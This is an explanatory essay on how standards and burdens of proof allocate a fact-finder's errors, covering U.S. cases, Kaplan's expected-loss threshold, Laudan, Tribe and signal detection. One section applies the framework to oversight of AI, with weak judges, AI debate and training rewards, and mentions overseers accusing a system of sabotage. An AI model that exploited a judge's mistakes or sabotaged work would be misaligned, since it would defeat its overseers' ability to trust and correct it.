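# Standards and burdens of proof as a way to allocate a fact-finder's errors

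## What standards and burdens of proof decide

A standard of proof is the degree of certainty a court requires before it accepts a disputed claim as fact. The burden of proof determines who loses when the evidence falls short. Courts need both because fact-finders (the judges, juries or administrative hearing officials who decide the facts) did not see the events in question and sometimes get them wrong. Cross-examination, better evidence and appeals can reduce these mistakes but not eliminate them. Lawmakers and judges therefore also have to choose which kind of mistake they would rather accept, and they do this mainly through standards and burdens of proof.

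The claimant is the party that asks for a finding. In a criminal trial the claimant is the prosecutor, who asks the jury to find the defendant guilty. In a civil suit it is usually the plaintiff, who asks for money or some other remedy. The claim is either true or false, and the fact-finder either accepts or rejects it, so every case ends in one of four ways.

| | The claim is true | The claim is false |
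|---|---|---|
| Fact-finder accepts the claim | Correct acceptance (in a criminal trial, a guilty person's conviction) | False acceptance (a false conviction) |
| Fact-finder rejects the claim | False rejection (a false acquittal) | Correct rejection (an innocent person's acquittal) |

A jury could avoid all false acceptances by never convicting anyone, or all false rejections by convicting everyone. Real standards lie between these extremes. If the evidence stays the same, a stricter standard prevents some false acceptances but causes more false rejections, and a looser one does the reverse. The U.S. Supreme Court's *In re Winship* (1970), which made the American criminal standard a constitutional rule, repeats an earlier decision's point that litigation always carries a margin of error, and that a court shrinks this margin for one party by requiring the other to persuade the fact-finder.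 The margin shrinks only for that party, and the total number of errors may stay the same or rise.

### The three standards

American courts use three main standards of proof. In *Addington v. Texas* (1979), the U.S. Supreme Court arranged them on a scale by how each divides the risk of error between the two sides.

The lowest standard is preponderance of the evidence, or the balance of probabilities in English law, under which the claimant wins if the claim is more likely true than not. It governs ordinary civil suits, typically disputes over money between private parties, where society has little stake in who wins and the parties can share the risk of error about equally. It remains the default in American civil litigation, as the U.S. Supreme Court confirmed in *E.M.D. Sales, Inc. v. Carrera* (2025). Sales representatives had sued a food distributor for unpaid overtime, and the trial court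 ruled for them because the company had not shown by clear and convincing evidence that they fell under an exemption. The justices unanimously held that a preponderance was enough and sent the case back. They said a higher standard applies when a statute or the Constitution requires one or, in rare cases, when the government seeks unusually coercive action against an individual, such as stripping someone of citizenship.

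The middle standard, clear and convincing evidence, usually applies in those situations. It requires the fact-finder to firmly believe that the claim is true, not just find it slightly more likely than not. Some jurisdictions apply it to civil allegations of fraud, where the defendant's reputation is at stake as well as money. The Constitution requires it before a state may permanently end a parent's rights over a child.

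Addington's case shows why a court might want a middle standard. His mother had asked a Texas court to commit him indefinitely to a state mental hospital. He conceded that he was mentally ill but disputed that he was dangerous. One Texas court thought the state should have to prove its case beyond a reasonable doubt, and a higher one thought a preponderance was enough. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected both standards. It reasoned that the individual and the state should not share the risk of error equally, because indefinite confinement harms the individual far more than a failed petition harms the state. But psychiatric diagnosis is so uncertain that the state might never be able to prove dangerousness beyond a reasonable doubt, which would leave people in serious need of treatment without it. The Court also expected doctors, relatives and friends to notice a mistaken commitment and get it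 corrected. Its choice of standard therefore depended on what could be proved and whether mistakes could be corrected, as well as on the harm each error does.

Criminal trials use the highest standard, proof beyond a reasonable doubt. Under this standard, society bears almost the whole risk of error and accepts that some guilty people will go free. The standard still does not require certainty. To guarantee that no innocent person was convicted, the state would have to prove guilt beyond all doubt, which it could hardly ever do.

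*Winship* is an unusually direct example of the standard of proof changing a verdict. In 1967 a New York Family Court judge found that a 12-year-old boy had entered a locker and stolen $112 from a woman's pocketbook. State law let the judge decide such cases on a preponderance of the evidence. When the boy's lawyer objected that the theft had not been proved beyond a reasonable doubt, the judge agreed but replied that the statute required a preponderance "and a preponderance it is". He ordered the boy into a training school for eighteen months, which could be extended yearly until he turned eighteen, for a total of six years. New York's highest court upheld the order by four votes to three and suggested that the difference between the two standards was tenuous. The U.S. Supreme Court was unpersuaded, because the trial judge had distinguished the two standards and made a finding that he might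 not have made under the stricter one.

### Burdens and presumptions

A standard of proof sets how much proof is enough, and the burden of proof determines which party bears the consequence when there is too little. "Burden of proof" covers two rules, which the U.S. Supreme Court (2005) distinguished in *Schaffer v. Weast*. The burden of persuasion determines which party loses if the fact-finder remains unconvinced at the end. The burden of production determines which party must present evidence on an issue at a given stage, and a party that fails to present enough can lose the issue before the fact-finder weighs it. The burden of production can shift between the parties during a hearing, but the burden of persuasion on an issue stays with one party throughout.

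*Schaffer* is a civil counterpart to *Winship*, in which the burden moved from the parents to the school district while the standard stayed the same. American law requires public school districts to write an individual education programme for each disabled child, and parents who think the programme inadequate can challenge it at a hearing. The parents of Brian Schaffer, a boy with learning disabilities and speech-language impairments, rejected the programme that a Maryland district offered, enrolled him in a private school and sought to have the district pay for it. The judge at the hearing put the burden of persuasion on the parents and ruled for the district. A federal court then held that the burden was on the district and sent the case back. The hearing judge reconsidered, found the evidence evenly balanced, and ruled for the parents.

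The parents later lost in the U.S. Supreme Court, which held that the burden lies where it usually does, on the party seeking relief, in this case the family. This is the default because a claimant generally wants to change the present state of affairs and should therefore bear the risk of failing to justify the change. The ruling also means that a school district bears the burden when it challenges a programme at such a hearing.

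The burden of persuasion seldom matters only under the preponderance standard, where it decides exact ties, which the justices also remarked are very rare. Under a higher standard, the party with the burden also loses when the evidence favours it but not by enough. This happens in many more cases than exact ties do, and the evidence before the *Winship* judge put that case among them.

Courts often make defendants prove defences and exemptions, so the burden does not always rest on whoever started the lawsuit. In *E.M.D. Sales* the employees were the plaintiffs, but the company had to prove that the overtime exemption covered them because it relied on that exemption. This made the company the claimant on that issue. The claimant is the party that wants the fact-finder to accept a particular proposition, and it can change from one issue to the next within a single trial.

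A presumption is a conclusion that the fact-finder must start from and keep until enough evidence displaces it. The best known, the presumption of innocence, is an instruction about what to do when proof is lacking, not an estimate of how many defendants are actually innocent. The prosecutor's burden and the reasonable-doubt standard give it practical effect. For example, in an 1895 murder case that the U.S. Supreme Court recalled in *Winship*, the trial judge had told the jurors that they must convict if the evidence on the defendant's sanity was equally balanced. The Supreme Court reversed the conviction because a reasonable doubt about whether the man was legally capable of the crime entitled him to an acquittal. In *Schaffer*, the parents wanted, in effect, a presumption that every education programme is invalid until the district shows otherwise, but the justices found no support for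 it in the statute.

### Where the criminal standard came from

English judges weighed wrongful convictions against wrongful acquittals long before anyone spoke of reasonable doubt. *n Guilty Men* (Volokh 1997), a half-comic survey of the maxim that it is better to acquit *n* guilty people than to convict one innocent person, traces the values they gave *n*. John Fortescue, an English chief justice, wrote in 1471 that he would rather see twenty evildoers escape death than one man unjustly condemned. In the seventeenth century the judge Matthew Hale put the figure at five. Hale admitted that many people he considered undoubtedly guilty of witchcraft would escape under the doctrine, because direct evidence was hard to come by. William Blackstone settled on ten in the 1760s, in his *Commentaries* on English law, and *n* has been called the Blackstone ratio ever since. Increase Mather, a New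 England minister, had already used ten in 1692, during the Salem witch trials.

Other writers set the ratio much higher. Volokh cites Benjamin Franklin, who thought it better for a hundred guilty people to go free than for one innocent person to suffer, and the twelfth-century jurist Maimonides, who put the number at a thousand. Figures this far apart look more like expressions of conviction than calculations. The philosopher Jeremy Bentham complained that authors were bidding against one another for public applause, and pointed out that if no risk to the innocent is acceptable, courts can punish nobody.

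The legal historian James Whitman argues that courts adopted the reasonable-doubt formula, especially in the 1780s, to reassure jurors that they could convict without risking damnation, rather than out of concern for the accused. His essay for the History News Network, *What Are the Origins of “Reasonable Doubt”?*, summarises his book on the subject. In older Christian teaching, a judge who imposed death or mutilation while in doubt about guilt committed a mortal sin, so the safe course for anyone in doubt was not to act. Whitman argues that English jurors took this danger seriously, and that pamphlets warned them a wrongful conviction would bring God's vengeance on their families, trades and souls. Gallanis, reviewing the book, explains that the formula let jurors convict safely so long as their hesitation fell short of a reasonable doubt.

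If Whitman is right, the formula was first meant to make convictions easier. Telling jurors that only reasonable doubts count will make them convict more often if they thought any doubt forbade it, and less often if they would have convicted on a mere probability, so the effect depends on how cautious they were to begin with. The surviving instructions do not settle what the judges intended. In a London arson trial of July 1784, which opens Gallanis's *Reasonable Doubt and the History of the Criminal Trial*, the judge told the jury to resolve any reasonable doubt in the prisoner's favour. That wording protects the prisoner, but it could equally have comforted an anxious juror.

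Whatever its original purpose, American law now treats the reasonable-doubt standard as a protection for the accused. In *Winship*, the U.S. Supreme Court held that due process requires proof beyond a reasonable doubt of every fact necessary to constitute the crime charged before a defendant can be convicted, and that the rule covers children accused of acts that would be crimes if adults committed them. The majority reasoned that a defendant stands to lose both liberty and good name, and that the public will not respect criminal law if it suspects that courts condemn innocent people. Justice Harlan's concurrence grounded the standard in the relative harm of convicting an innocent person and acquitting a guilty one. Justice Black dissented because the Constitution sets out several features of a criminal trial in detail but does not mention this standard.

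Two years later, in *Ivan v. City of New York* (1972), the U.S. Supreme Court applied the rule retroactively, reasoning that its major purpose was to cure a defect in truth-finding. This is true of only one column of the table above. The standard guards against convicting innocent people, but it also leads to the acquittal of some guilty people whom a lower standard would have convicted, and those acquittals are factual errors too.

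### From the courtroom to AI oversight

People who oversee AI systems face the same kind of decision. A system produces an answer, code or a plan, and a judge rules on whether it is right. The judge may be a person, another AI model, or a verifier (a program or model that marks outputs as right or wrong). Often the judge is weaker than the system and could neither have done the task itself nor fully check the result, much as jurors in a fraud trial could not have kept the accounts they hear about. Some proposals try to help such a judge by borrowing the adversarial form of a trial. In AI debate, for example, one AI defends an answer and another attacks it. The ruling may also serve as a reward in training, where developers adjust the system to produce more of the kinds of output that win approval, so the judge's mistakes can shape how the system behaves afterwards.

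In this setting the claimant is the AI that presents its answer as correct, or the developer that presents its system as safe. Accepting a wrong answer is a false acceptance, the counterpart of convicting an innocent person, and rejecting a right answer is a false rejection, the counterpart of acquitting a guilty one. An AI that claims its answer is correct is in the prosecutor's position, even though it is the one being examined. The presumption of innocence protects a defendant against a claim that someone else has made and not yet proved, so a judge who withholds acceptance until the AI proves its own claim is acting consistently with that presumption. If an overseer accuses a system of sabotage and asks for a finding to that effect, the overseer becomes the claimant and the system the defendant. The comparison leaves open how high the standard of proof for an AI's claims should be. The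 majority in *Winship* justified proof beyond a reasonable doubt by what a human defendant stands to lose, whereas the harm from wrongly accepting an AI's answer depends on what people do with it.

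## Setting the threshold from the costs of error

In 1968 the American legal scholar John Kaplan published a formula for how sure a jury should be before it convicts. He took it from decision theory, the mathematical study of choice under uncertainty, in which a person chooses the option with the smallest expected loss. A jury has to convict or acquit without knowing for certain what happened, just as an oil company has to decide whether to drill before it knows how much oil is there. Kaplan's formula gives the probability of guilt above which convicting has a smaller expected loss than acquitting.

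### Deriving the rule

The formula uses three quantities. P is the probability that the defendant is guilty, as the fact-finder judges it after hearing all the evidence, so the probability of innocence is 1 − P. C1 is the loss from convicting an innocent person rather than acquitting them. C2 is the loss from acquitting a guilty person rather than convicting them.

Nobody in the courtroom can control the actual loss, because nobody knows for certain which verdict is correct. As Biedermann, Caruso and Kotsoglou explain in *Decision Theory, Relative Plausibility and the Criminal Standard of Proof* (2021), the fact-finder can at best compare expected losses. The expected loss of a verdict is the harm it does if it is wrong, multiplied by the probability that it is wrong. A conviction is wrong if the defendant is innocent, so its expected loss is (1 − P) × C1. An acquittal is wrong if the defendant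 is guilty, so its expected loss is P × C2. Convicting is the better choice when its expected loss is the smaller of the two:

(1 − P) × C1 < P × C2

Multiplying out the left side gives C1 − P × C1. Adding P × C1 to both sides gives C1 < P × (C1 + C2), and dividing by C1 + C2 leaves Kaplan's rule:

P > C1 / (C1 + C2)

Only the ratio of the two losses matters, so they can be in any unit.

| Loss from a false conviction : loss from a false acquittal | Calculation | Convict when the probability of guilt exceeds |
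|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 1 / (1 + 1) | 50% |
| 3:1 | 3 / (3 + 1) | 75% |
| 10:1 | 10 / (10 + 1) | 91% |

Suppose a jury puts the probability of guilt at 80%. If a false conviction is three times as bad as a false acquittal, convicting has an expected loss of 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 and acquitting has an expected loss of 0.8 × 1 = 0.8, so the jury should convict. If a false conviction is ten times as bad, the expected loss from convicting rises to 2 while the loss from acquitting stays at 0.8, so the jury should acquit on the same evidence. By the same rule, a threshold of 95% makes sense only if a false conviction is nineteen times as bad as a false acquittal.

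C1 and C2 are each the difference in value between two outcomes, which is why their definitions say "rather than". The legal scholar Laurence Tribe gives an example in *Trial by Mathematics* (Tribe 1971). A fact-finder rates the four possible outcomes of a trial on a scale from 0 to 1, giving 1 to convicting a guilty person, 2/3 to acquitting an innocent one, 1/2 to acquitting a guilty one and 0 to convicting an innocent one. The 2/3 means that the fact-finder is indifferent between acquitting an innocent person for certain and taking a gamble with a two-thirds chance of the best outcome and a one-third chance of the worst. C1 is then 2/3 − 0 = 2/3, and C2 is 1 − 1/2 = 1/2. The threshold is therefore 4/7, or about 57%, which many people would find alarmingly low for a criminal trial.

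The formula breaks down if either loss is negative. A jury might dislike a defendant so much that it would rather convict him even if he were innocent, in which case no amount of doubt would make it acquit. It might also think the penalty too harsh even for a guilty person, and then no amount of proof would make it convict. DeKay (1996) notes in *The Difference between Blackstone-Like Error Ratios and Probabilistic Standards of Proof* that Kaplan recognised both possibilities.

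The same rule applies outside criminal law. For any claim, C1 is the loss from accepting it when it is false, and C2 is the loss from rejecting it when it is true.

### Who should fix the costs

Justice Harlan cited Kaplan's article within two years of its publication, in his concurrence in the U.S. Supreme Court case *Winship*. He wrote that the choice of standard should "reflect an assessment of the comparative social disutility" (economists' term for harm) "of each" kind of error. He thought the two errors equally serious in a private suit over money, which corresponds to a ratio of 1:1 and a threshold of 50%. In a criminal trial, he considered it "far worse" to convict an innocent person than to free a guilty one.

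Tribe objected that Harlan's reasoning does not justify requiring proof beyond a reasonable doubt. If the aim is only to make false convictions rarer than false acquittals, he argued, the prosecution would need to meet a higher standard than a civil plaintiff, but clear and convincing evidence might be enough. DeKay thinks this misreads Harlan, who was comparing how much harm the errors do and claimed only that a lower standard shifts the balance of errors towards false convictions. DeKay's reading fits the text of the concurrence better, but Harlan called a false conviction "far worse" without giving a ratio of harms. Any ratio above 1:1 gives a threshold above 50%, and it takes about 10:1 to reach 90%.

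Harlan wrote of harm to society, whereas Kaplan's model has the fact-finder weigh the harm from convicting or acquitting the particular defendant. Tribe argued that the fact-finder should not do this weighing. Jurors do not like to think that an innocent person has endured a trial, or that the real offender is still at large, so they may hope that the defendant is guilty. That hope can bias how they see the evidence and, if they also set the standard, lead them to demand less proof. Two defendants facing the same charge on the same evidence could then receive different verdicts because one jury minded false convictions less. Tribe concluded that lawmakers should choose the standard for whole classes of trials and leave the fact-finder to decide what happened.

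The Supreme Court took a similar view in *Santosky v. Kramer* (1982), which DeKay quotes. The case was about ending parental rights, and the Court said it had never approved choosing the standard case by case, because the parties and the fact-finder need to know from the outset how the risk of error will be divided.

Criminal records illustrate a risk of having jurors weigh the costs of error. American courts usually keep a defendant's earlier convictions out of the prosecution's main case. Kaplan attributed this to the risk that jurors might see little harm in wrongly convicting someone with a record, and so might accept weaker proof. Tribe replied that if this reasoning is rational under the formula but unacceptable in law, the formula must leave something out. In his view, it omits the principle that a defendant should have to answer only the precise charge against him, and that someone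 with a long record should still be able to stay out of court by obeying the law.

Tribe acknowledged that legislators may give too little weight to the harm of a false conviction, because the voters who matter most to them may run little risk of false arrest. Jurors are more likely to come from the groups that would suffer that harm. He thought this might be a reason to leave juries more discretion over the standard, provided they did not have to express it as a number.

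A lawmaker also needs facts that Kaplan's formula omits, such as how many innocent people come to trial and how easily a prosecutor can make one of them look guilty. Tribe sketched a method that would use these facts. Research would first establish which combinations of correct and false convictions are achievable with the available resources, and the lawmaker would then decide which trade-offs are acceptable. In Tribe's illustration, a lawmaker who starts with 60% of guilty defendants and 1% of innocent ones convicted would accept convicting 1.5% of the innocent to convict 65% of the guilty, and 2% to convict 70%. The best achievable combination might be 80% of the guilty and 1.2% of the innocent, and the lawmaker would look for rules that produce it. Tribe doubted that anyone could state such preferences sensibly without knowing how the extra convictions would come about. Someone who would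 accept them from better police work might refuse them if they required weakening the right to silence.

### How much worse is a false conviction?

If we take each ratio that Volokh collected to mean that one false conviction is as bad as *n* false acquittals, we get the following thresholds.

| *n* | Who gave the figure | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The Roman emperor Trajan | 50% |
| 5 | Matthew Hale | 83% |
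| 10 | William Blackstone | 91% |
| 20 | John Fortescue | 95% |
| 100 | Benjamin Franklin | 99% |
| 1,000 | Maimonides | 99.9% |
| 5,000 | Ian McKenzie, a former British police superintendent | 99.98% |

These people were describing how many guilty defendants they would let go, and DeKay shows that a 91% threshold does not in general produce ten false acquittals for every false conviction. The table still shows where the disagreement matters. Raising the ratio from 1 to 10 raises the threshold by 41 percentage points, while raising it from 100 to 1,000 adds less than one. The choice between Trajan's ratio and Blackstone's would therefore often affect a verdict, but the choice between Franklin's and Maimonides's seldom would, because a jury could hardly tell 99% from 99.9%.

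A single ratio may also be too crude to fit every crime. The Victorian jurist James Fitzjames Stephen, whom Volokh quotes, compared Blackstone's maxim to arming soldiers with bad guns because it is better to miss ten enemies than to hit one friend. Stephen thought the right ratio depended on what the guilty men had been doing and, to some extent, on how the innocent man had come under suspicion.

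The philosopher Larry Laudan tried to replace the maxims with data on what guilty people do after an acquittal. Laudan (2008), in *The Elementary Epistemic Arithmetic of Criminal Justice*, proposed comparing an innocent person's risk of being falsely convicted of a serious crime with their risk of being attacked by someone a court has falsely acquitted. Laudan (2018), in *Different Strokes for Different Folks*, estimated that a serial offender who wrongly goes free commits about 1.2 serious crimes over the three years he would otherwise have spent in prison. He counted a false conviction as 2.2 harms, one to the innocent prisoner and about 1.2 from crimes by the real offender, who is still free. With these figures, Kaplan's formula gives a threshold of 2.2 / (2.2 + 1.2), or about 65%.

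For first-time offenders, Laudan lowered the estimated harm of a false acquittal to 0.4 crimes, because studies of rearrest suggested that they reoffend at about a third of the rate of serial offenders. This raises the threshold to 85%. He proposed keeping proof beyond a reasonable doubt for first-time offenders and using clear and convincing evidence, which he put at roughly 70%, for serial offenders. He accepted that this would send more innocent people to prison. He thought the proposal was compatible with *Winship*, since courts already give repeat offenders longer sentences because of the danger they pose.

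These thresholds depend heavily on how Laudan weighs the harms. He counts years of wrongful imprisonment as a single harm, equal to one crime against one victim. If wrongful imprisonment were ten times as bad, his formula would give 11.2 / (11.2 + 1.2), or 90%, even for serial offenders. The thresholds also depend on counting the real offender's later crimes in C1, the loss from convicting an innocent person *rather than acquitting* them. The real offender is at large whichever verdict the jury returns, so those crimes belong in C1 only if an acquittal would lead the police to catch him. If it would not, Laudan's figures give 1 / (1 + 1.2), or 45%, which would let a jury convict a serial offender who was probably innocent of the crime charged. Few people would accept that result, which suggests that one unit understates the harm of a wrongful prison term.

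Laudan's proposal would also be hard to reconcile with keeping criminal records from the jury. Jurors told to apply the lower standard would know that the defendant had a record.

Dei Vecchi, in *Laudan's Error. Reasonable Doubt and Acquittals of Guilty People*, disputes Laudan's claim that the reasonable-doubt standard produces a vast number of false acquittals. Laudan had long complained that the standard has no settled meaning. American judges have explained it variously as an abiding conviction of guilt, a high probability, and the absence of any doubt that would make a prudent person hesitate. He also thought that it describes a juror's state of mind instead of setting a level of evidence. Dei Vecchi argues that if these criticisms are right, Laudan cannot also say that the standard is too high. He finds no adequate basis for Laudan's estimate of the number of false acquittals, or for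 blaming them on this standard in particular. Laudan's count of acquittals makes that blame harder to justify, because it includes charges that prosecutors drop before any jury has applied a standard.

This reply does not address Laudan's argument about harm, which Dei Vecchi expressly sets aside. Kaplan's formula uses the harm done by each error, not the number of errors, so the 65% threshold does not depend on how many guilty people juries acquit. An argument against that threshold has to challenge the weights assigned to those harms. Dei Vecchi's objection does undermine Laudan's claim that false acquittals do more harm in total than false convictions.

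Harlan treated the two errors as equally serious in ordinary civil suits over money, and scholars have generally assumed the same of civil law as a whole. Hazel disputes this in *Asymmetric Error Costs in Civil Law* (2024), citing many kinds of civil case in which courts have recognised that wrongly finding for the plaintiff does more harm than wrongly finding for the defendant. They include defamation, deportation and antitrust suits, challenges to patents and, in some states, fraud. The imbalance tends to arise where losing would restrict someone's liberty, do serious and permanent harm, take away an important right already granted, or leave a stigma. Courts usually respond by requiring clear and convincing evidence. If that means a probability of about 75%, it implies that wrongly finding for the plaintiff is about three times as bad as wrongly finding for the defendant.

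Hazel's main example is *New York Times Co. v. Sullivan* (1964). An Alabama jury had awarded a city commissioner $500,000 over a newspaper advertisement by supporters of Martin Luther King Jr. that contained some factual errors. The Supreme Court reasoned that wrongly punishing speech does more harm than leaving some false statements unpunished, because fear of lawsuits would stop people from speaking about public affairs. It raised the standard of proof and also required officials to prove that the statement was false and that the publisher either knew this or recklessly disregarded the truth. Hazel considers these further requirements important because raising the standard is the tool courts use most but also the least reliable, since jurors struggle to tell the standards apart.

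### Is a standard of proof a probability?

Kaplan's formula assumes that a fact-finder can attach a probability to a claim and compare it with a threshold. Courts do not ask juries to do this. Even Harlan, who accepted the logic of comparing the harm from each kind of error, quoted the evidence scholar John Henry Wigmore's remark that nobody had yet found a way to measure the intensity of human belief. Harlan thought the traditional phrases were imprecise but still conveyed different degrees of confidence.

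Tribe thought that juries should not use a number even if they could. A juror who votes to convict at a 95% probability of guilt is telling the defendant that a one-in-twenty chance of punishing an innocent person is acceptable. In his view, a system that convicts one innocent defendant in a hundred despite everyone's best efforts is very different from one that instructs juries to aim for a 1% error rate. A court shows respect for the accused by insisting on the greatest certainty reasonably attainable, and announcing an error rate would undermine this. This argument concerns what juries should say and think, and has less force against a lawmaker who uses the formula in private to compare standards. Tribe thought the problem was less serious there, but not absent. A community that had openly decided to convict twelve innocent people in order to convict 800 guilty ones would find it hard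 to keep saying that it never deliberately sacrifices the innocent.

Tribe also objected that the formula treats C1 and C2 as fixed. A false conviction may seem worse if the jury had serious doubts than if it was almost certain, in which case the losses depend on P. He showed that if they change linearly with P, the comparison of expected losses becomes a quadratic equation, which can have two solutions between 0 and 1. There might then be no single threshold above which the jury should always convict.

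DeKay showed that this cannot happen under Tribe's own assumption, so long as both errors always cause some loss. Convicting has the higher expected loss when the defendant is certainly innocent, and acquitting does when he is certainly guilty. The difference between the two expected losses therefore has opposite signs at P = 0 and P = 1, and a quadratic curve with opposite signs at two points crosses zero only once between them. Suppose the loss from a false conviction falls steadily from 10 when P is 0 to 5 when P is 1, while the loss from a false acquittal stays at 1. The jury should then convict when (10 − 5P) × (1 − P) is less than P, which happens once P exceeds about 85%. Letting the loss vary with P moves the threshold but does not create a second one. A more complicated relationship between doubt and loss could still produce several thresholds, but anyone proposing one would have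 to explain why the losses behave that way.

Another problem is the kind of evidence used to calculate the probability. In *People v. Collins* (1968), a California robbery case that Tribe discusses at length, witnesses had described a blonde woman with a ponytail and a Black man with a beard and moustache in a partly yellow car. The prosecutor assumed a frequency for each feature, multiplied the frequencies together, and told the jury that there was one chance in twelve million that the accused couple were innocent. The jury convicted, and the state's supreme court reversed. The prosecutor had no evidence for the frequencies and had multiplied them as if the features were unrelated, although men with beards often have moustaches too. The witnesses might also have been mistaken.

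The prosecutor confused how rare the description was with how likely the couple were to be innocent. If one couple in twelve million fit the description and twenty-four million couples might have committed the robbery, about two of those couples would match. With no other evidence, the chance that a matching couple was innocent would be about one in two.

Better arithmetic would have solved the problem in *Collins*, but it does not help with a case devised by the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen, in which the arithmetic is correct. Of the thousand people watching a rodeo, 499 paid and 501 are gatecrashers. The organiser sues one spectator for the price of admission, with no evidence about him except these numbers. The probability that he did not pay is 50.1%, above the 50% threshold for a civil suit. The organiser should therefore win under Kaplan's rule, but most people think the organiser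 should lose. Under the same rule, the organiser could also win against every other spectator and collect a thousand admission fees when only 501 are owed.

Kaplan's rule minimizes errors here, as it is meant to. Finding against all thousand spectators produces 499 errors, and finding for all of them produces 501. If the rule still seems wrong, neither the number of errors nor the size of the probability explains why. Most people would still object to finding against everyone if 900 of the thousand had not paid, yet courts readily accept the word of an eyewitness who is less than 90% reliable.

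Enoch, Spectre and Fisher propose that evidence must be sensitive to the truth, meaning that if the claim had been false, the fact-finder would probably not have reached the same conclusion. If this spectator had paid, a witness would probably not have reported seeing him climb the fence, but the count of 900 gatecrashers would have fallen by only one, and the statistical case against him would look almost the same. Similarly, the police in *Collins* arrested the couple because they seemed to fit the description, and they would have fitted it just as well if they were innocent. A DNA match, however, can be sensitive even though experts express it as a number, because an innocent suspect's sample would probably not have matched.

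Sensitivity explains the common reaction to the rodeo case, but requiring it would lead to more errors. With 900 gatecrashers, a court that rejects every claim makes 900 errors, while one that accepts every claim makes 100. Enoch, Spectre and Fisher do not think courts should give up that much accuracy just so that their verdicts count as knowledge. They look to incentives for a justification instead, since a spectator who would lose on the head count whether or not he paid has no reason to pay. A defender of Kaplan could respond by giving C1 a higher value for errors that rest on statistics alone. But C1 would then depend on the kind of evidence as well as on the verdict, which is close to Tribe's complaint that the way a court reaches an outcome affects how bad the outcome is.

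The legal scholar Ronald Allen rejects the division between statistical and other evidence. Allen argues in *On the Significance of Batting Averages and Strikeout Totals* that people interpret statistics using the same experience and background knowledge that they bring to testimony. On this view, a fact-finder in the rodeo case would look beyond the 50.1% figure and might wonder why the organiser has no ticket records and no witnesses. Allen also argues that verdicts for the more plausible story reduce errors whatever the type of evidence, as long as more plausible stories are more often true.

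Allen and Michael Pardo have developed this into a general account of proof called relative plausibility, which Biedermann and colleagues set out and examine. It uses no numerical threshold. In a civil case, the fact-finder compares the two sides' explanations and finds for the better one. If one person sues another over an unpaid $500 loan and the defendant replies that he never received the money, the fact-finder asks which story better explains the evidence. A criminal case has two steps. The prosecution must first offer a plausible explanation that includes every element of the crime. If it does, the jury must still acquit if there is also a plausible explanation consistent with innocence, even if the prosecution's explanation is better.

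This is probably closer to what happens at a trial, where the lawyers present competing stories and nobody mentions a percentage. It also avoids translating "clear and convincing" into a number. The critic Dale Nance, whom Biedermann and colleagues cite, objects that it leaves the hard part unexplained. Telling jurors that the innocent explanation must be "plausible" doesn't help them much in deciding how strong a doubt must be before it is reasonable, because they still need to know how plausible the explanation must be.

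Biedermann and colleagues suggest that Kaplan's approach can fill this gap without replacing Allen and Pardo's. They treat judging whether a story is plausible as a decision under uncertainty. A jury may reject a true defence story as implausible or accept a false one, so how readily it should accept the story depends on the harm each mistake would do. Jurors can therefore compare explanations without calculating anything, but whoever tells them what counts as a reasonable doubt still has to decide how much worse it is to convict an innocent person than to acquit a guilty one.

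## Predicting how many errors a threshold produces

Kaplan's formula turns Blackstone's ten-to-one ratio into a 91% threshold for conviction, but that threshold need not produce ten false acquittals for every false conviction. DeKay showed in 1996 that it can produce any ratio of errors, including more false convictions than false acquittals. The ratio depends on the share of defendants who are actually guilty (the base rate) and on how well the jury can tell guilty defendants from innocent ones.

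Ten is a ratio of harms in Kaplan's formula but, read literally, a ratio of people in Blackstone's maxim. We can't predict the number of errors from the threshold without knowing how sure juries are across all the cases they hear. Suppose they hear 1,000 defendants and always judge the probability of guilt accurately. If that probability is 90% for every defendant, they acquit everyone, with 900 false acquittals and no false convictions. If it is 92% for every defendant, they convict everyone, with 80 false convictions and no false acquittals. If it is 99% for half the defendants and 1% for the other half, they make five errors of each kind. Hamer (2004), in *Probabilistic standards of proof, their complements and the errors*, likewise treats an assumption about the certainty reached across the flow of cases as necessary for any such prediction.

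The two meanings of "ten" are easy to confuse. In *Ballew v. Georgia* (1978), a case about jury size, the U.S. Supreme Court discussed a study that weighted the two harms at 10:1. The Court called this weighting "perhaps not an unreasonable assumption". DeKay points out that the study had taken its weights from Blackstone's maxim, which the Court did not mention.

### The signal-detection model

Signal detection theory describes the flow of cases more realistically. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science traces it to the nineteenth-century psychologist Gustav Fechner, who studied how people perceive weight. Someone who repeatedly compares a 20-gram weight with an 18-gram one will occasionally feel that the lighter one is heavier, because the nervous system adds random noise. Fechner assumed that the sensations from each weight follow a bell curve, and that mistakes happen where the two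 curves overlap. The encyclopedia also gives the example of a criminal trial, where the jury must decide between guilt and innocence from noisy evidence.

When the model is applied to a court, each defendant gets a score for the strength of the evidence against them. Innocent defendants' scores vary because one may have an alibi while another happens to look like the robber. Guilty defendants' scores vary too, because some leave fingerprints and some do not. The simplest version assumes that each group's scores follow a bell curve and that the two curves have the same width, with the guilty defendants' curve further to the right.

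We measure scores in standard deviations, a unit of spread such that about 68% of a bell curve lies within one unit of its middle. If the innocent curve is centred on 0, the guilty curve is centred on d′ (pronounced "d-prime"), which is the distance between the two centres. When d′ is 0, the curves coincide and the evidence is useless. As d′ grows, the curves overlap less and the jury can more easily tell the guilty from the innocent.

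The jury convicts everyone whose score is above a cutoff. The area under the innocent curve to the right of the cutoff is the share of innocent defendants the jury convicts. The area under the guilty curve to the left of the cutoff is the share of guilty defendants it acquits. Moving the cutoff to the right means the jury convicts a smaller share of innocent defendants and acquits a larger share of guilty ones.

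A single accuracy figure mixes together the effects of separation and cutoff. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the example of two people trying to pick out faces they have seen before. One recognises 84% of the old faces and mistakes 16% of the new ones for old. The other recognises 98% of the old faces but also mistakes half of the new ones for old. In the model, both have a d′ of 2, so their memories are equally good, but their average accuracy is 84% and 74% because the second person says "old" more readily. Similarly, a jury that makes more mistakes than another may be just as good at weighing evidence but apply a different standard.

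### From a probability to a cutoff

The likelihood ratio connects a 91% standard, which is a probability of guilt, to the cutoff, which is a score. It is the probability of seeing the evidence if the defendant is guilty, divided by the probability of seeing it if the defendant is innocent. Multiplying the odds of guilt before the evidence (the prior odds) by the likelihood ratio gives the odds afterwards. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism*, the prior odds are 1 to 1,000, a hair match has a likelihood ratio of 40 and an independent DNA match has one of 200. The odds afterwards are 1/1,000 × 40 × 200, or 8 to 1. That is a probability of 89%, just short of a 91% threshold, which requires odds of 10 to 1.

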